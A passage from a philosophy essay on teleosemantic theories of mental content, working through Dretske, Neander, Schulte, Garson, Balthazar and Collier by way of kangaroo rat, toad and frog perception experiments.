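Dretske next considered an organism with two ways of detecting the same thing. For example, a kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by its look or by its rattle. The look produces a retinal pattern, S₁, and the rattle produces a pattern of activity in the ear, S₂. Either pattern is enough to produce a further state, R, which makes the rat jump away.

Suppose that R has occurred 100 times, with a snake there each time, and that sight caused it on 60 occasions and sound on the other 40. These figures are only for illustration. Then:

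- Pr(S₁ | R) = 0.6
- Pr(S₂ | R) = 0.4
- Pr(snake | R) = 1

R indicates neither S₁ nor S₂ by Dretske's standard of certainty, but it does indicate a snake, because a snake was the cause common to all 100 cases. And if R never indicated S₁, it can hardly have acquired the function of indicating it. The second route therefore lets a state indicate something distant without indicating the particular intermediate condition through which it does so, which was impossible for the bacterium. The two routes can also belong to a single sense that uses different signs of the same thing, as Dretske allows.

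Once R has the function of indicating snakes, it can be false. A length of hose in the grass may cause S₁ and then R, and R would be in error because there is no snake. Having two routes to R isn't enough to make this an error, since R's occurrence guarantees only that there is "a snake or something that looks or sounds like one". The appeal to function has to exclude the hose, on the grounds that R persisted among kangaroo rats because of its connection with snakes, not hoses.

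Function doesn't exclude another disjunction as easily. R indicates neither S₁ nor S₂, but it does indicate "S₁ or S₂", because one of them was present on all 100 occasions. Face neurons raised the same difficulty, because many retinal patterns could lead to the same firing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with a bacterium that has a light sensor as well as a magnet. That cell's state could still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and a third or fourth route would only add more alternatives to the disjunction.

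### Animals that learn new signs

Dretske saw the objection and answered that some animals can add to the list. Suppose the kangaroo rat can form associations. After meeting several rattlesnakes that it can see or hear, it comes to respond to their smell too, so that a smell-produced state, S₃, now causes R on its own. Later it might learn to respond to something else, perhaps a certain kind of track in the sand.

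At any given time, a finite list covers all the stimuli that trigger R. But the list grows from "S₁ or S₂" one month to "S₁ or S₂ or S₃" the next, and a rat with different experiences will have a different list. If R has one content throughout the rat's life, no such list can be that content. The connection to snakes stays the same, because it is how each new stimulus joins the list.

This training doesn't have to end, unlike the learning period in Dretske's earlier theory. The argument depends on the rat being able to keep learning.

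Loewer, in *From Information to Intentionality* (1987), was an early critic of Dretske's account, and philosophers still disagree about whether learning solves the distality problem. One worry is that a kangaroo rat's senses limit which stimuli it could ever learn to connect with R. A list of all those stimuli would be enormous, but it wouldn't change from month to month. R never occurs without something on the list, so R indicates with certainty that something on the list is present. The rat's open-ended learning then seems to affect only which parts of the list are in use at the moment. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that learning and time-invariant meaning do not make misrepresentation possible in the way Dretske wanted.

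The first of Daniel Dennett's two objections is that if learning can give a state a definite function, natural selection should be able to as well. Both work by trial and error, one within a life and the other over many generations. Dennett's example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske accepted that such behaviour involves no beliefs, but it is hard to see why acquired wiring could have a definite function and inherited wiring could not, when both exist because of their past effects. Someone could reply for Dretske that the ability to recruit new signs is what matters, and that this ability may be innate. The reply works for the rat but not for the cuckoo, which did not learn its behaviour.

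Dennett's second objection, which goes further, starts with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Suppose its owner ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. The machine's accepting state is physically the same as before. But if a Panamanian bottler chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state is now about quarter-balboas, and an American quarter counts as a fake. Most people would say this is only a matter of how we talk about machines. Dennett thinks the same is true of animals, including people, because natural selection gave them their functions much as the bottler gave the machine one. Where two accounts of a function are equally good, he says, there is no further fact about which is right. On this view, Dretske was right about the bacterium but wrong to think that learning would make the rat's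 case different in kind.

Karen Neander was mainly concerned with perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that she first wrote raises the objection that a learning requirement seems to rule out misrepresentation in innate sensory systems. If content required learning, a newborn animal that saw an edge where there was none would not be making a perceptual error, because it had not learned to see edges. Some psychologists also think certain basic concepts are innate. In 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for determinate content, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour. That makes his view of perception more plausible, but leaves unexplained how an innate perceptual state comes to be about a distant object.

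### Garson's repair

Garson thinks Dretske gave a sound answer but described it badly. Calling the snake R's *time-invariant* content suggests that R also has a time-varying content, namely whatever list is current. Dretske would then simply be declaring that only the invariant content counts.

Garson corrects this by looking at which mechanism has a function, since content is supposed to follow function. Kangaroo rats as a species have a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits. They have no mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to S₁, S₂ and S₃ in particular, which are just the stimuli a given rat happens to have learned. So the content of R is not a finite list, even for one rat at one moment.

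The repair also deals with the long list of everything the rat could learn to respond to. A rat that jumped away from a smell on the list that it had never connected with anything would be malfunctioning, so the mechanism doesn't have the function of responding to everything on the list.

But the repair allows a new proximal candidate. If the function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning has recruited, R could represent that a recruited stimulus is present. This content isn't a finite list, and it stays the same while the individual stimuli change. It also concerns only what is happening at the rat's sense organs and some facts about the rat's past.

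This candidate differs from the snake when the rat learns a bad sign. Suppose the rat met three snakes near a creosote bush, and now the smell of creosote sets off R. When the rat smells creosote, R is always true if it represents that a recruited stimulus is present, but usually false if it represents a snake. Garson can say that the learning mechanism has the function of recruiting signs *of snakes*, because that is what made it worth having, and that recruiting creosote was therefore a failure. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the content depend on the function of the learning mechanism, and someone could ask the same question about that function that Dretske asked about the magnet. The learning mechanism detects snakes only through the stimuli that the rat already responds to, so selection for recruiting signs of snakes was also selection for recruiting stimuli that accompany S₁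 and S₂.

Still, the rat is better placed than the bacterium, because it can learn to stop responding to a stimulus that no longer accompanies snakes, if its mistakes have consequences it can detect. Nothing in the simplified bacterium could revise the link between the field and oxygen. Garson's repair gives the most defensible version of Dretske's argument, but it applies only to animals that learn. Garson reasonably treats this limit as an empirical fact about which creatures escape the disjunction problem, not as an extra principle. The problem still remains for innate cases.

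### Whether M is a representation at all

The argument so far has mostly concerned which content M or R would have. Since the bacterium's M has no definite content, one could say that it was never a representation. Whether M represents anything at all is a different question, and some philosophers would say it doesn't even if its content were clear.

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that scientists use the word "representation" much too freely. He compares inner representations with the solid spheres that carried the stars in Ptolemy's astronomy. The spheres explained how the stars kept their places while turning around the earth. Copernicus had the earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed carrying, yet he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks that representations helped explain the mind in the older theories that treated it as a computer manipulating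 symbols, but that many newer theories use the word for states that don't have that explanatory role. He points out that if any inner state that responds to a particular input represents it, even a purely mechanical account of the mind becomes a representational one, and we learn almost nothing from the claim that minds use representations.

Ramsey is criticizing what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. According to Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey holds that scientists rely on this notion when they attribute representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and even the trap of a Venus flytrap. Ramsey demands that a theory say what a state does inside the system that makes it a representation. The fact that the state stands for something has to help explain how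 the system works. Otherwise the state is a causal relay, like a switch that passes on an effect.

The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and, at a certain height, closes a valve. Its position varies reliably with the water level, it affects what happens next, and somebody put it there for this purpose. We can fully explain how it works by saying that it rises and pushes the valve shut, without adding that it represents the water level. The same seems to be true of M. The field turns the chain of crystals, the chain turns the cell, and the cell swims. Saying that M also represents the field, or the water, adds nothing to this account of the steering.

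Tyler Burge draws a related distinction between sensory registration and perception. In sensory registration, a state depends reliably on some stimulation and has the biological function of responding to it. Perception can be accurate or inaccurate about things in the environment. For Burge, the difference lies in perceptual constancies. A sheet of white paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, although it sends very different amounts of light to the eye, because the visual system separates what is due to the paper from what is due to the lighting. The magnet makes no such separation and responds in the same way to the earth's field and to a bar magnet's field running in the same direction, so M counts as registration.

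Burge also objects that every teleosemantic theory applies too widely, because functions occur throughout biology and he thinks representation is rarer. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, accepts some of Burge's claims about perception but argues that a theory based on the functions of producers can incorporate them and so avoid the objection. If he is right, someone can accept a teleosemantic theory without attributing representations to bacteria.

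Others see no reason to avoid it. In the comments on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a philosophy blog post, one reader replies that neuroscientists use "representation" to mean roughly an indicator, so Ramsey's conclusion must be about some other notion. Gualtiero, another participant, answers that Ramsey accepts this point about usage but denies that what the neuroscientists describe is genuine representation. Akagi defends the usage itself. He keeps the receptor notion and adds a background condition that scientists attribute such representations only to systems they regard as organisms. This excludes the cistern float but would apparently include the bacterium, which is an organism.

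A liberal can add that representation helps to explain failure, since whether M is true explains why cells in undisturbed mud live and those under the bar magnet die. But we can also explain the deaths without mentioning representation or truth. The magnet turned the cells upwards, and there was oxygen above them. This causal explanation leaves out the mechanism's purpose, which we can account for with the notion of function alone, and a heart has a function without representing anything. The liberal view is consistent, but it gives Ramsey no example of something that only representation could explain, and a liberal must still choose among the three columns of the table.

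### Does a second route make the difference?

Dretske added the extra route for the sake of content, but a popular test suggests that it might also make R more than a relay. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson finds this test in Ramsey and several others. It requires that a representation not be tied to specific stimulus conditions. M fails because it depends entirely on the field. R might pass because it can occur through sight or sound and doesn't depend on either one alone.

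This meets the requirement only on a weak reading. R doesn't need any particular stimulus, but it always needs some stimulus, and it then passes the effect on to the legs. A doorbell with one button at the front door and one at the back is independent of each button in the same sense, but it is still a relay. Under Ganson's stronger formulation, the state must help explain performance that is free of any specific stimulus, and an extra button doesn't provide that. A second route doesn't meet Burge's requirement either, since two triggers can set off the same alarm without anything separating the object's contribution from that of the viewing conditions.

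In the rat that learns the smell, R's connection with snakes has a larger role, because it explains why the smell came to cause R. In his 1988 theory, Dretske makes a similar claim about outputs. Conditioning connects an inner state to a movement because the movement suits the condition that the state indicates, so what the state indicates helps explain how the animal came to be wired this way. Ramsey can accept this and reply that it explains how the rat acquired a good relay. Once the wiring is in place, the smell causes R and R causes the jump, whether or not we mention a snake. That seems right about a rat that does nothing else with R.

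The reply is harder to make about a rat whose behaviour is more flexible. Suppose it sees a snake go into a burrow and, an hour later, takes a longer way home to avoid the entrance, though it can't see, hear or smell any sign of the snake. The rat's inner state has no present stimulus to relay, and the state's connection with the snake's position explains why the detour was a good one. Ward (2026) proposes that a state which directs behaviour is a representation only if it isn't tied to particular behaviours. The rat's state would meet that condition if it could also lead the rat to freeze or drum its feet, depending on what else is going on. M, by contrast, is tied to the field and to a single heading.

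## The toad's prey cells: giving the input side a function

Dretske's appeal to learning left innate perception unexplained. Toads are a good test for other theories because, once they have changed from tadpoles into land animals, they can pick out prey by sight without any experience of catching it, as Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. Karen Neander built a theory of perceptual content around the brain cells involved. Like Dretske, she gives the input side a function, but her theory doesn't require the animal to learn. On her theory, a state's content depends on what the system that produces the state has the function of responding to.

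### Moving stripes past a toad

Toads hunt moving objects and are sensitive to how an object is oriented relative to its direction of movement. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, tested this by moving a black square, 2.5 mm on each side, around the toad at a distance of 7 cm against a white background. They lengthened the square in steps, up to 25 mm, either along its direction of movement, like a crawling worm, or vertically, across that direction, which they called an "antiworm".

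A toad starts to catch prey by turning towards it. If a dummy keeps circling the toad, the toad has to keep turning, so the number of turns per minute measures how prey-like the dummy is to the toad. In tests on 20 toads, lengthening a worm-like stripe increased the number of turns, within limits, while lengthening an upright stripe steadily reduced it.

The researchers compared these results with recordings from single cells in paralysed toads. For each class of cell, they correlated its response curve with the curve of the toads' behaviour.

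| Class of cell | Cells recorded | Correlation with behaviour, worm-like stripes | Correlation with behaviour, upright stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 (thalamus and pretectum) | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) (optic tectum) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) (optic tectum) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the upright stripes, not the worm-like ones, separate the classes. The best match is with the T5(2) cells in the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain. Each correlation compares curves based on only five stripe lengths, so the small gap between T5(2) and R2 is weak evidence.

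Recordings from freely moving toads provide stronger evidence. Ewert reports that when a worm-like stripe entered the part of the visual field that a T5(2) cell covers, the cell's firing rose sharply, and the toad turned towards the stripe just after the peak. When the same stripe was upright, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Damage to the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the T5(2) cells, abolished this difference in both the cell's firing and the toad's behaviour. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells makes a toad begin prey-catching movements when no prey is present.

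Ewert and colleagues found no cells that responded only to one shape, and small squares also activate T5(2) cells. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, mentions a natural example of an unsuitable trigger, the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*. It tastes bad to toads, but it activates the cells and the toad tries to catch it. Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because their activity measures how probable it is that an object belongs to the category the toad treats as prey. That is a claim about the information the cells carry, and they also carry information about worms, moving strips of cardboard and the light coming from both.

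### Which property does the causing

Neander's answer, set out most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), relies on what she calls a response function. For her, to respond to something is to be caused by it to do something. A perceptual state R has the content "C is present" if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to C, in virtue of its being C. This function is a selected one, so it depends on what earlier systems of this type responded to.

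The words "in virtue of" matter because a worm has many properties and they needn't all contribute to the firing. Neander uses a counterfactual test, which Balthazar sets out in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. Suppose that an event has two properties, D and Q. It causes the firing in virtue of being D, and not in virtue of being Q, if three things are true:

1. The event caused the firing.
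2. If the event had been D but not Q, the firing would still have occurred.
3. If the event had been Q but not D, the firing would not have occurred.

Let D be the property of being small, elongated and moving along its length, and let Q be the property of being food. A strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise is D but isn't food, and it makes the cells fire. A worm dragged past sideways is food but isn't D, and the experiments with upright stripes suggest it would hardly affect the cells. So the worm causes the firing because it is D rather than because it is food. The same two cases give the same result if Q is the property of being a worm.

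The test also distinguishes between properties that happen to occur together. Suppose every worm the toad's ancestors met was brown. The cells would still have fired at a grey worm, but not at a brown thing of the wrong shape, so brownness isn't part of the content.

Neander's theory therefore solves the property problem for the toad. Responding to such shapes was useful because it led to food, but selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value that the visual system never had, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On a theory that starts from what the toad's snap needs to succeed, the content would be "food" instead.

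Her answer implies fewer perceptual errors than one might expect. A toad that snaps at cardboard has made no perceptual mistake, because the cardboard is small, elongated and moving. The cells do misrepresent when damage to the pretectal thalamus makes them fire at an upright stripe. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes frogs with damage to the thalamus that try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. So a perceptual state can be false without involving a mistake about food, but in toads most false states will come from faults in the visual system or from odd viewing conditions.

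Neander defends this result by arguing that it helps explain vision. T5(1) cells, which are sensitive to worm-like stripes, excite T5(2) cells, while TH3 cells, which are sensitive to upright stripes, inhibit them. We can therefore explain how the circuit comes to favour one arrangement of shape and movement over another without referring to food. This is a good reason to say that the state represents visible features if we want content to explain the processing, but Collier wants it to explain more.

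The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by Green (2017) that casts doubt on one part of the proposed content, movement. Green argues that, on Neander's causal requirement, a state that seems to represent a thing moving from one place to the next really represents something in the first place and then something in the second. If he is right, "moving" doesn't belong in the content of the toad's state in the way Neander supposes.

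### Why light remains a candidate

The counterfactual test compares two properties of one event. The worm's passing and the arrival of light at the toad's eye are separate events in one causal chain, so the test does not settle which of them the cells represent. If we extended it to separate events, the result would be the light, because a film of a worm would produce that light and set off the cells without a worm, while a worm crawling past in total darkness would not set them off.

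The appeal to selection does not help here either, just as it did not help with the dog and the retinal pattern. Neander accepts that if selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of responding to the worm-like object, the light, the pattern on the retina and earlier brain states, and on her basic theory, all of these are contents of the T5(2) state.

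She therefore adds the condition that the content is the end that the other responses serve as means. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to small moving things, not the other way round, so the content is small moving things.

Neander also describes this as an asymmetry of information. She defines information causally, so effects carry information about their causes but not the reverse. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern, so the worm is the content. The asymmetry depends on her definition, because if carrying information only means changing a probability, causes also carry information about their effects.

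Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that this condition can make a state represent something too far back in the chain of causes. In his example, as Garson retells it, a species of insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to catch these insects only when they are red. The potassium makes the insect red, the red surface affects the light, and the light affects the toad's brain. The toad responds to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so on Neander's condition its visual state represents that something rich in potassium is there.

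Neander can exclude an ordinary worm's nutritional value because it isn't what makes the worm long and thin, and so isn't a link in the causal chain that leads to the T5(2) cells. But the insect's potassium is a link in the chain, so nothing in her theory excludes it.

Neander could accept that toads see potassium. But she denied that they see food on the grounds that vision deals with visible surface features before anything hidden, and seeing potassium would fit badly with that reason. The insect is imaginary, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schulte thinks that real cases, such as smell, arguably cause the same trouble. Price and Artiga worry instead that the added condition may be inconsistent with Neander's basic idea. Schulte defends her on that point and objects only to the resulting contents.

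### One state behind many retinal images

Schulte keeps Neander's response functions but replaces her means-and-ends condition. On his account, a perceptual state has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism keeps the state the same when the stimulation at the eye changes but the object's size, shape or colour does not.

An elongated object 1 cm high takes up 2° of the toad's visual field from top to bottom at a distance of about 29 cm, and 32° at about 1.7 cm. Schulte says that the toad's visual system normally produces the same T5(2) state in both cases. A dummy 2.5 mm high at 7 cm also takes up about 2°, so the toad could not judge an object's size from the angle alone. Its visual system must somehow allow for distance.

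On the past occasions that gave the system its function, the retinal images had many different sizes, so no single type of image was always present, but a small elongated moving object was, at least on the occasions that mattered. Schulte concludes that the system has the function of responding to such objects and not to any particular retinal image. He assumes that a state's normal cause must be present on every one of those occasions, which Balthazar calls the Breadth Requirement.

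The experiments support Schulte's description of the cells, with a qualification. In their 1978 paper, Ewert and colleagues reported that toads catching prey respond to an object's absolute size, but that cells in paralysed toads respond to its visual angle. They had no data to explain how the brain converts one into the other. Ewert later reported tests on freely moving toads, using squares of different sizes at different distances. In these toads, cells in the tectum responded to absolute size, while retinal cells still responded to visual angle. So the tectal cells do show size constancy, but this seems to require an animal that can move, and it arises somewhere after the retina.

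The 1978 paper also points out that size constancy can't explain how toads tell a worm-like stripe from an upright one, because the two are the same size. This matters for Schulte's argument because an object elongated along its path casts an image elongated along the image's own path, whatever the distance. Part of the supposed distal content therefore has a constant counterpart on the retina. Schulte could answer that this image isn't enough to produce the state, since a snake can cast one too. Only the combination of the right shape and the right absolute size produces it, and that combination has no such simple counterpart.

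Constancy alone leaves two problems, and Schulte adds a condition to solve each. The first is the problem about disjunctions that Dretske also faced. No single retinal image was always present, but one or another from a long list was, so constancy doesn't rule out that the state represents the whole list. Under Schulte's naturalness condition, a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. This favors "a small elongated moving thing" over the list. Under his immediacy condition, if several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate of them. In the potassium case, this selects the insect's redness over its potassium.

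Neander's condition moves content outwards to the end that the other responses serve, whereas Schulte's immediacy condition moves it back towards the animal once naturalness has removed the unsuitable candidates. His theory therefore depends heavily on there being no cause at the eye that is as natural as the object, because the immediacy condition would make that cause the content instead.

### Whether constancy improves on Dretske

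Garson prefers to insert Dretske's solution into Neander's theory, and he has three objections to Schulte's. He argues that the appeal to constancy is a special case of Dretske's appeal to several routes. The kangaroo rat's routes could run through different senses, whereas a constancy mechanism turns many stimuli into one state within a single sense. Schulte's reason for thinking that constancy secures distal content is also Dretske's, so Garson sees no argument for restricting the solution to constancy mechanisms. He compares this to arguing that knowledge requires *justified* true belief only on the grounds that nobody can know what is false or what they don't believe. Those grounds support requiring true belief, but not justification.

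Schulte can reply that his theory is only about sensory perception. Garson anticipates this and answers that a more general theory is better if it works equally well. A better reason for the restriction is that the doorbell with two buttons has several routes to one output but doesn't perceive anything. In 2015, Schulte had already drawn on Burge to exclude such cases. Constancy may therefore help him explain both what makes a state a perceptual representation and what it represents. Garson considers only the second when comparing the theories.

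Garson next objects to the naturalness condition. He agrees that it gives the right result but thinks it is ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to rule out the disjunctions, which Dretske had ruled out by appealing to learning.

A defender of Schulte could say that naturalness matters to explanation generally. A biologist who wants to know why selection favoured the toad's visual system learns more from "it responded to small moving things" than from a list of thousands of retinal images. That gives some independent support to preferring the less disjunctive cause, although it doesn't provide a way to measure naturalness in hard cases. The toad is also a poor example for Garson's alternative. Toads can learn, but they prefer worm-like things before they have caught any prey, so the content of that preference can't depend on their later recruiting new signs.

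In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) rejects all of Garson's criticisms. He argues that the Dretskean alternative fails because it has an empirical problem and a problem about response functions that change.

Garson's remaining objection concerns the immediacy condition. In the potassium case, everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. The open question is whether the state represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. This is a version of the property problem, which Garson says a solution to the distality problem needn't answer. He finds the immediacy condition plausible in itself.

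This is partly a matter of classification. The potassium and the redness belong to one object, as Garson says, but the potassium also causes the redness, so they are links in one causal chain. "Food" and "small, elongated and moving" are not related as cause and effect. Schulte's theory deals with the case, as a theory of content must however we classify it.

### The light that reaches the eye

Balthazar's criticism goes deeper, because he looks at how constancy mechanisms work. He first points out that having one isn't enough for Schulte's argument. Suppose the ancestors of some toads only ever met prey 7 cm away. An object 1 cm high then always cast an image about 8° high. Their visual systems could have coped with other distances but never had to. The 8° image was present on every occasion that mattered, just as the object was, so it satisfies the Breadth Requirement. It would still do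 so if their descendants later hunted at all distances, because the function comes from the earlier history.

In Balthazar's own version, the lighting never changes. He regards this as a minor complaint, and Schulte could revise the theory or accept an odd result because the history is so unusual. But the result would be worse than a tie between the object and the image. The 8° image is a single type, so it may be as natural as the object, and the immediacy condition would then select the image.

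His main argument applies even when the stimulation has varied a great deal. It concerns colour, and it starts with the light that reaches the eye from a surface. The intensity of this light is a product of three things:

light at the eye = illumination × reflectance × transmittance

Reflectance is the proportion of light the surface reflects, close to 1 for white and close to 0 for black. Transmittance is the proportion that gets through whatever lies between the surface and the eye. Light with an intensity of 3 might come from a white surface in dim light (3 × 1 × 1), from a middle-grey surface in brighter light (6 × 0.5 × 1), or from a white surface in that brighter light behind a haze that lets half the light through (6 × 1 × 0.5). The eye receives only the product, which doesn't determine the reflectance. Psychologists call this an inverse projection problem.

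A visual system can still do well by comparing different parts of the scene. Balthazar uses an early hypothesis that the system treats whatever sends the most light as white and judges everything else in proportion to it. Suppose two surfaces, A and B, fill the field of view. A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5. The air is clear, so we can ignore transmittance.

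| Scene | Illumination of A and B | Light at the eye from A and B | Reflectance the system assigns to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, even light | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Dim, even light | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Uneven light | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | 0.67 and 1 |

The light from A halves between the first scene and the second, but A looks white in both, which is an example of colour constancy. A system that relied on the absolute amount of light would see A in the dim scene as it had seen B in the bright one. The mechanism fails in the third scene, where B sends more light to the eye than A does, so B looks white and A looks greyish.

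Schulte's argument requires that nothing at the eye was the same on all the occasions when the system correctly produced its "white" state. The absolute amount of light varied, but the light from the white surface was always the brightest region. This is a fact about the light at the eye, and it satisfies the Breadth Requirement just as well as the whiteness of the surface does. It also controls what the system does, since the third scene shows that the system produces the state in response to the brightest region even when the surface isn't white. So the system seems to have the function of responding to the brightest region of light, and the distality problem returns.

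The choice affects what counts as an error. If the state represents a white surface, it is false of B in the uneven light, and psychologists are right to call this an illusion. If it represents the brightest region of light, it is true of B and there is no illusion.

Balthazar recognises that no real visual system relies on such a crude rule. But he argues that many more realistic models of colour constancy also use some feature of the stimulation as a stand-in for the surface's colour, though the feature differs between models. The point seems to extend to the toad. To judge absolute size, its visual system has to combine the size of the image with some cue to distance. The near object produces a large image and a cue for "near", while the far object produces a small image and a cue for "far". The relation between image and cue is the same in both cases, so they share a proximal condition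 after all. The data processing inequality gives a general reason to expect such a condition.

### How natural is whiteness?

Schulte's best reply appeals to the naturalness condition. Being white looks like a simple property of a surface, while being the brightest of several regions of light is a relation among them. Balthazar answers that relations can be perfectly natural, with distances in space and time as the standard examples. Schulte also measured unnaturalness by disjunctiveness, and "the brightest region" is not disjunctive.

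Balthazar also argues that the colour of a surface involves relations. In many materials, colour depends on which parts of the incoming light the electrons absorb. An electron can absorb a photon, a unit of light, only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant higher one. Visible photons have energies between about 1.8 and 3.1 electron volts. An electron with a vacant level 2 electron volts above it can therefore absorb visible light, but an electron whose only vacancy is 4 electron volts higher cannot, even if both start with the same energy. The cause is therefore the difference between two energies, which is a relation much like the difference in brightness between two regions of light.

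Schulte could instead refer to the surface's reflectance, its disposition to reflect a certain proportion of light at each wavelength, which sounds less relational. But very different physical features can give a surface this disposition, including electrons that absorb light, vibrating molecules and tiny structures that make light waves interfere. Some philosophers think a property with such varied bases is really disjunctive and therefore less natural, though others disagree. Balthazar concludes that there is no good reason to rank the distal property above the proximal one.

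This last step is the weakest part of his argument. Worms and strips of cardboard are made of very different stuff, but nobody infers from this that being 1 cm high is a disjunctive property. It isn't clear why reflecting half the light should be any different. And as constancy mechanisms become more realistic, the common feature of the stimulation becomes harder to describe except as "whatever makes this visual system produce this state", which is hardly a natural property. Schulte can therefore make a fair case for distal content, probably a better one for the toad's judgements of size than for colour. But the case now depends much less on constancy and mainly on naturalness, the part of his theory that Garson found ad hoc.

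### A function of being caused or a function of covarying

Collier agrees with Neander that T5(2) cells have a function on the input side but disagrees about what kind. Neander holds that the cells have the function of being caused to fire by something. Collier proposes that they have the function of *covarying* with something, so that their firing changes the probability that the thing is present. The thing doesn't have to cause the firing. A barometer's needle, for example, covaries with storms because a fall in air pressure both moves the needle and leads to the storm. The storm itself doesn't move the needle.

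The difference affects what the toad's state represents. The bad-tasting earthworm also sets the cells off, so being prey isn't what makes them fire. But their firing covaries with prey, and is useful to the toad for that reason. Collier therefore says the state has two contents, "worm-like thing" and "prey", while Neander's theory allows only "worm-like thing".

The cells' firing needn't covary very closely with the presence of prey. Suppose that a toad gains 10 units by catching prey and loses 2 on a wasted attempt (the figures are invented). If p is the probability of prey when the cells fire, going for the object is worthwhile whenever 10p is greater than 2(1 − p), or p is above one sixth. Building and running more reliable cells might use more resources than it saved. Collier argues that selection favours a state that goes with prey often enough, not necessarily the one that carries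 the most information.

He thinks two contents are an advantage because they explain different things. "Worm-like thing" explains how the visual circuit works, and "prey" explains why it makes sense for the toad to turn and snap when the cells fire. We explain people's behaviour in the same way. If somebody looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, the position of the needle doesn't fully explain why, so we add that they expected rain. He argues that Neander's theory can explain the toad's visual processing but can't fully explain its behaviour.

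Allowing non-causal relations may help with perception itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ganson has argued that some visual cues to distance are only statistically related to it, and that Neander's causal requirement can't accommodate states that depend on these cues. A toad has to take distance into account to judge size, so the problem could affect the size constancy that Schulte relies on.

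The drawback of Collier's proposal appears when a toad catches a red earthworm. The T5(2) state is true if it represents a worm-like thing and false if it represents prey. Collier doesn't count this as indeterminacy, because biologists use both contents in their explanations, and he would say that the toad has got one thing right and another wrong. But that standard is easy to meet. The cells also covary with patterns of light at the eye, and those patterns help to explain how the visual circuit works. By the same reasoning, the cells would have a third, proximal content.

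## The frog's snap: content fixed by what the response needs

Collier added "prey" to the content of the toad's state because doing so makes sense of the toad's behavior. Millikan and Papineau start from the animal's behavior. On their theories, a state represents the condition under which the response to it succeeds, even if something else usually causes the state. Much of the argument about these theories concerns the frog, which catches insects by shooting out its tongue.

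### What drives the cells

Earlier physiologists had tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) tried a wider range of things, including some that a frog would want to eat or escape from. They placed leopard frogs facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere and recorded from single optic nerve fibres and from where these fibres end in the tectum. They held objects against the inner surface with small magnets and moved them with a larger magnet outside.

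Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One group responded to sharp edges, moving or still; another to small dark things with a curved outline; a third to moving edges; and a fourth to dimming. All four worked in much the same way in bright and dim light. The philosophical discussion is about the fibres that respond to small dark things, which Lettvin and colleagues called net convexity detectors. Each of these fibres covers a small patch of the visual field.

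| What the experimenters did | Response of a convexity detector |
|---|---|
| Moved a dark object, 3° across or less, through the patch | Fired while the object passed |
| Moved a small dark object into the patch and left it there | Went on firing for a long time |
| Moved an 8° dark square through a 7° patch, edge first | None |
| Moved the 8° square through corner first | Good |
| Waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers about | None |
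| Moved a fly-sized object across the photograph | Excellent |
| Fixed the fly-sized object to the photograph and moved both | None |
| Used an object lighter than its background | Almost none |

The fibres fired most when the object was about half as wide as the patch, and jerky movement excited them more than smooth movement. Lettvin and colleagues admitted they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers", but their general rule was more cautious. They took a fibre to measure whichever quality of a stimulus excites it most, which here is something like "small, dark, convex and moving against the background", a quality bugs share with many other things.

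The frogs in these experiments lay still under a moist cloth, so the recordings don't show that convexity detectors trigger the snap. But the behaviour Lettvin and colleagues describe fits the recordings. A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat. Philosophers usually add that it will snap at a small metal pellet.

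Let R be the state that comes between seeing and snapping. Treating R as one state is a simplification. Bergman (2021) points out in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that real frogs use several visual cues and vary their response with the prey's distance and angle.

### Working back from a meal

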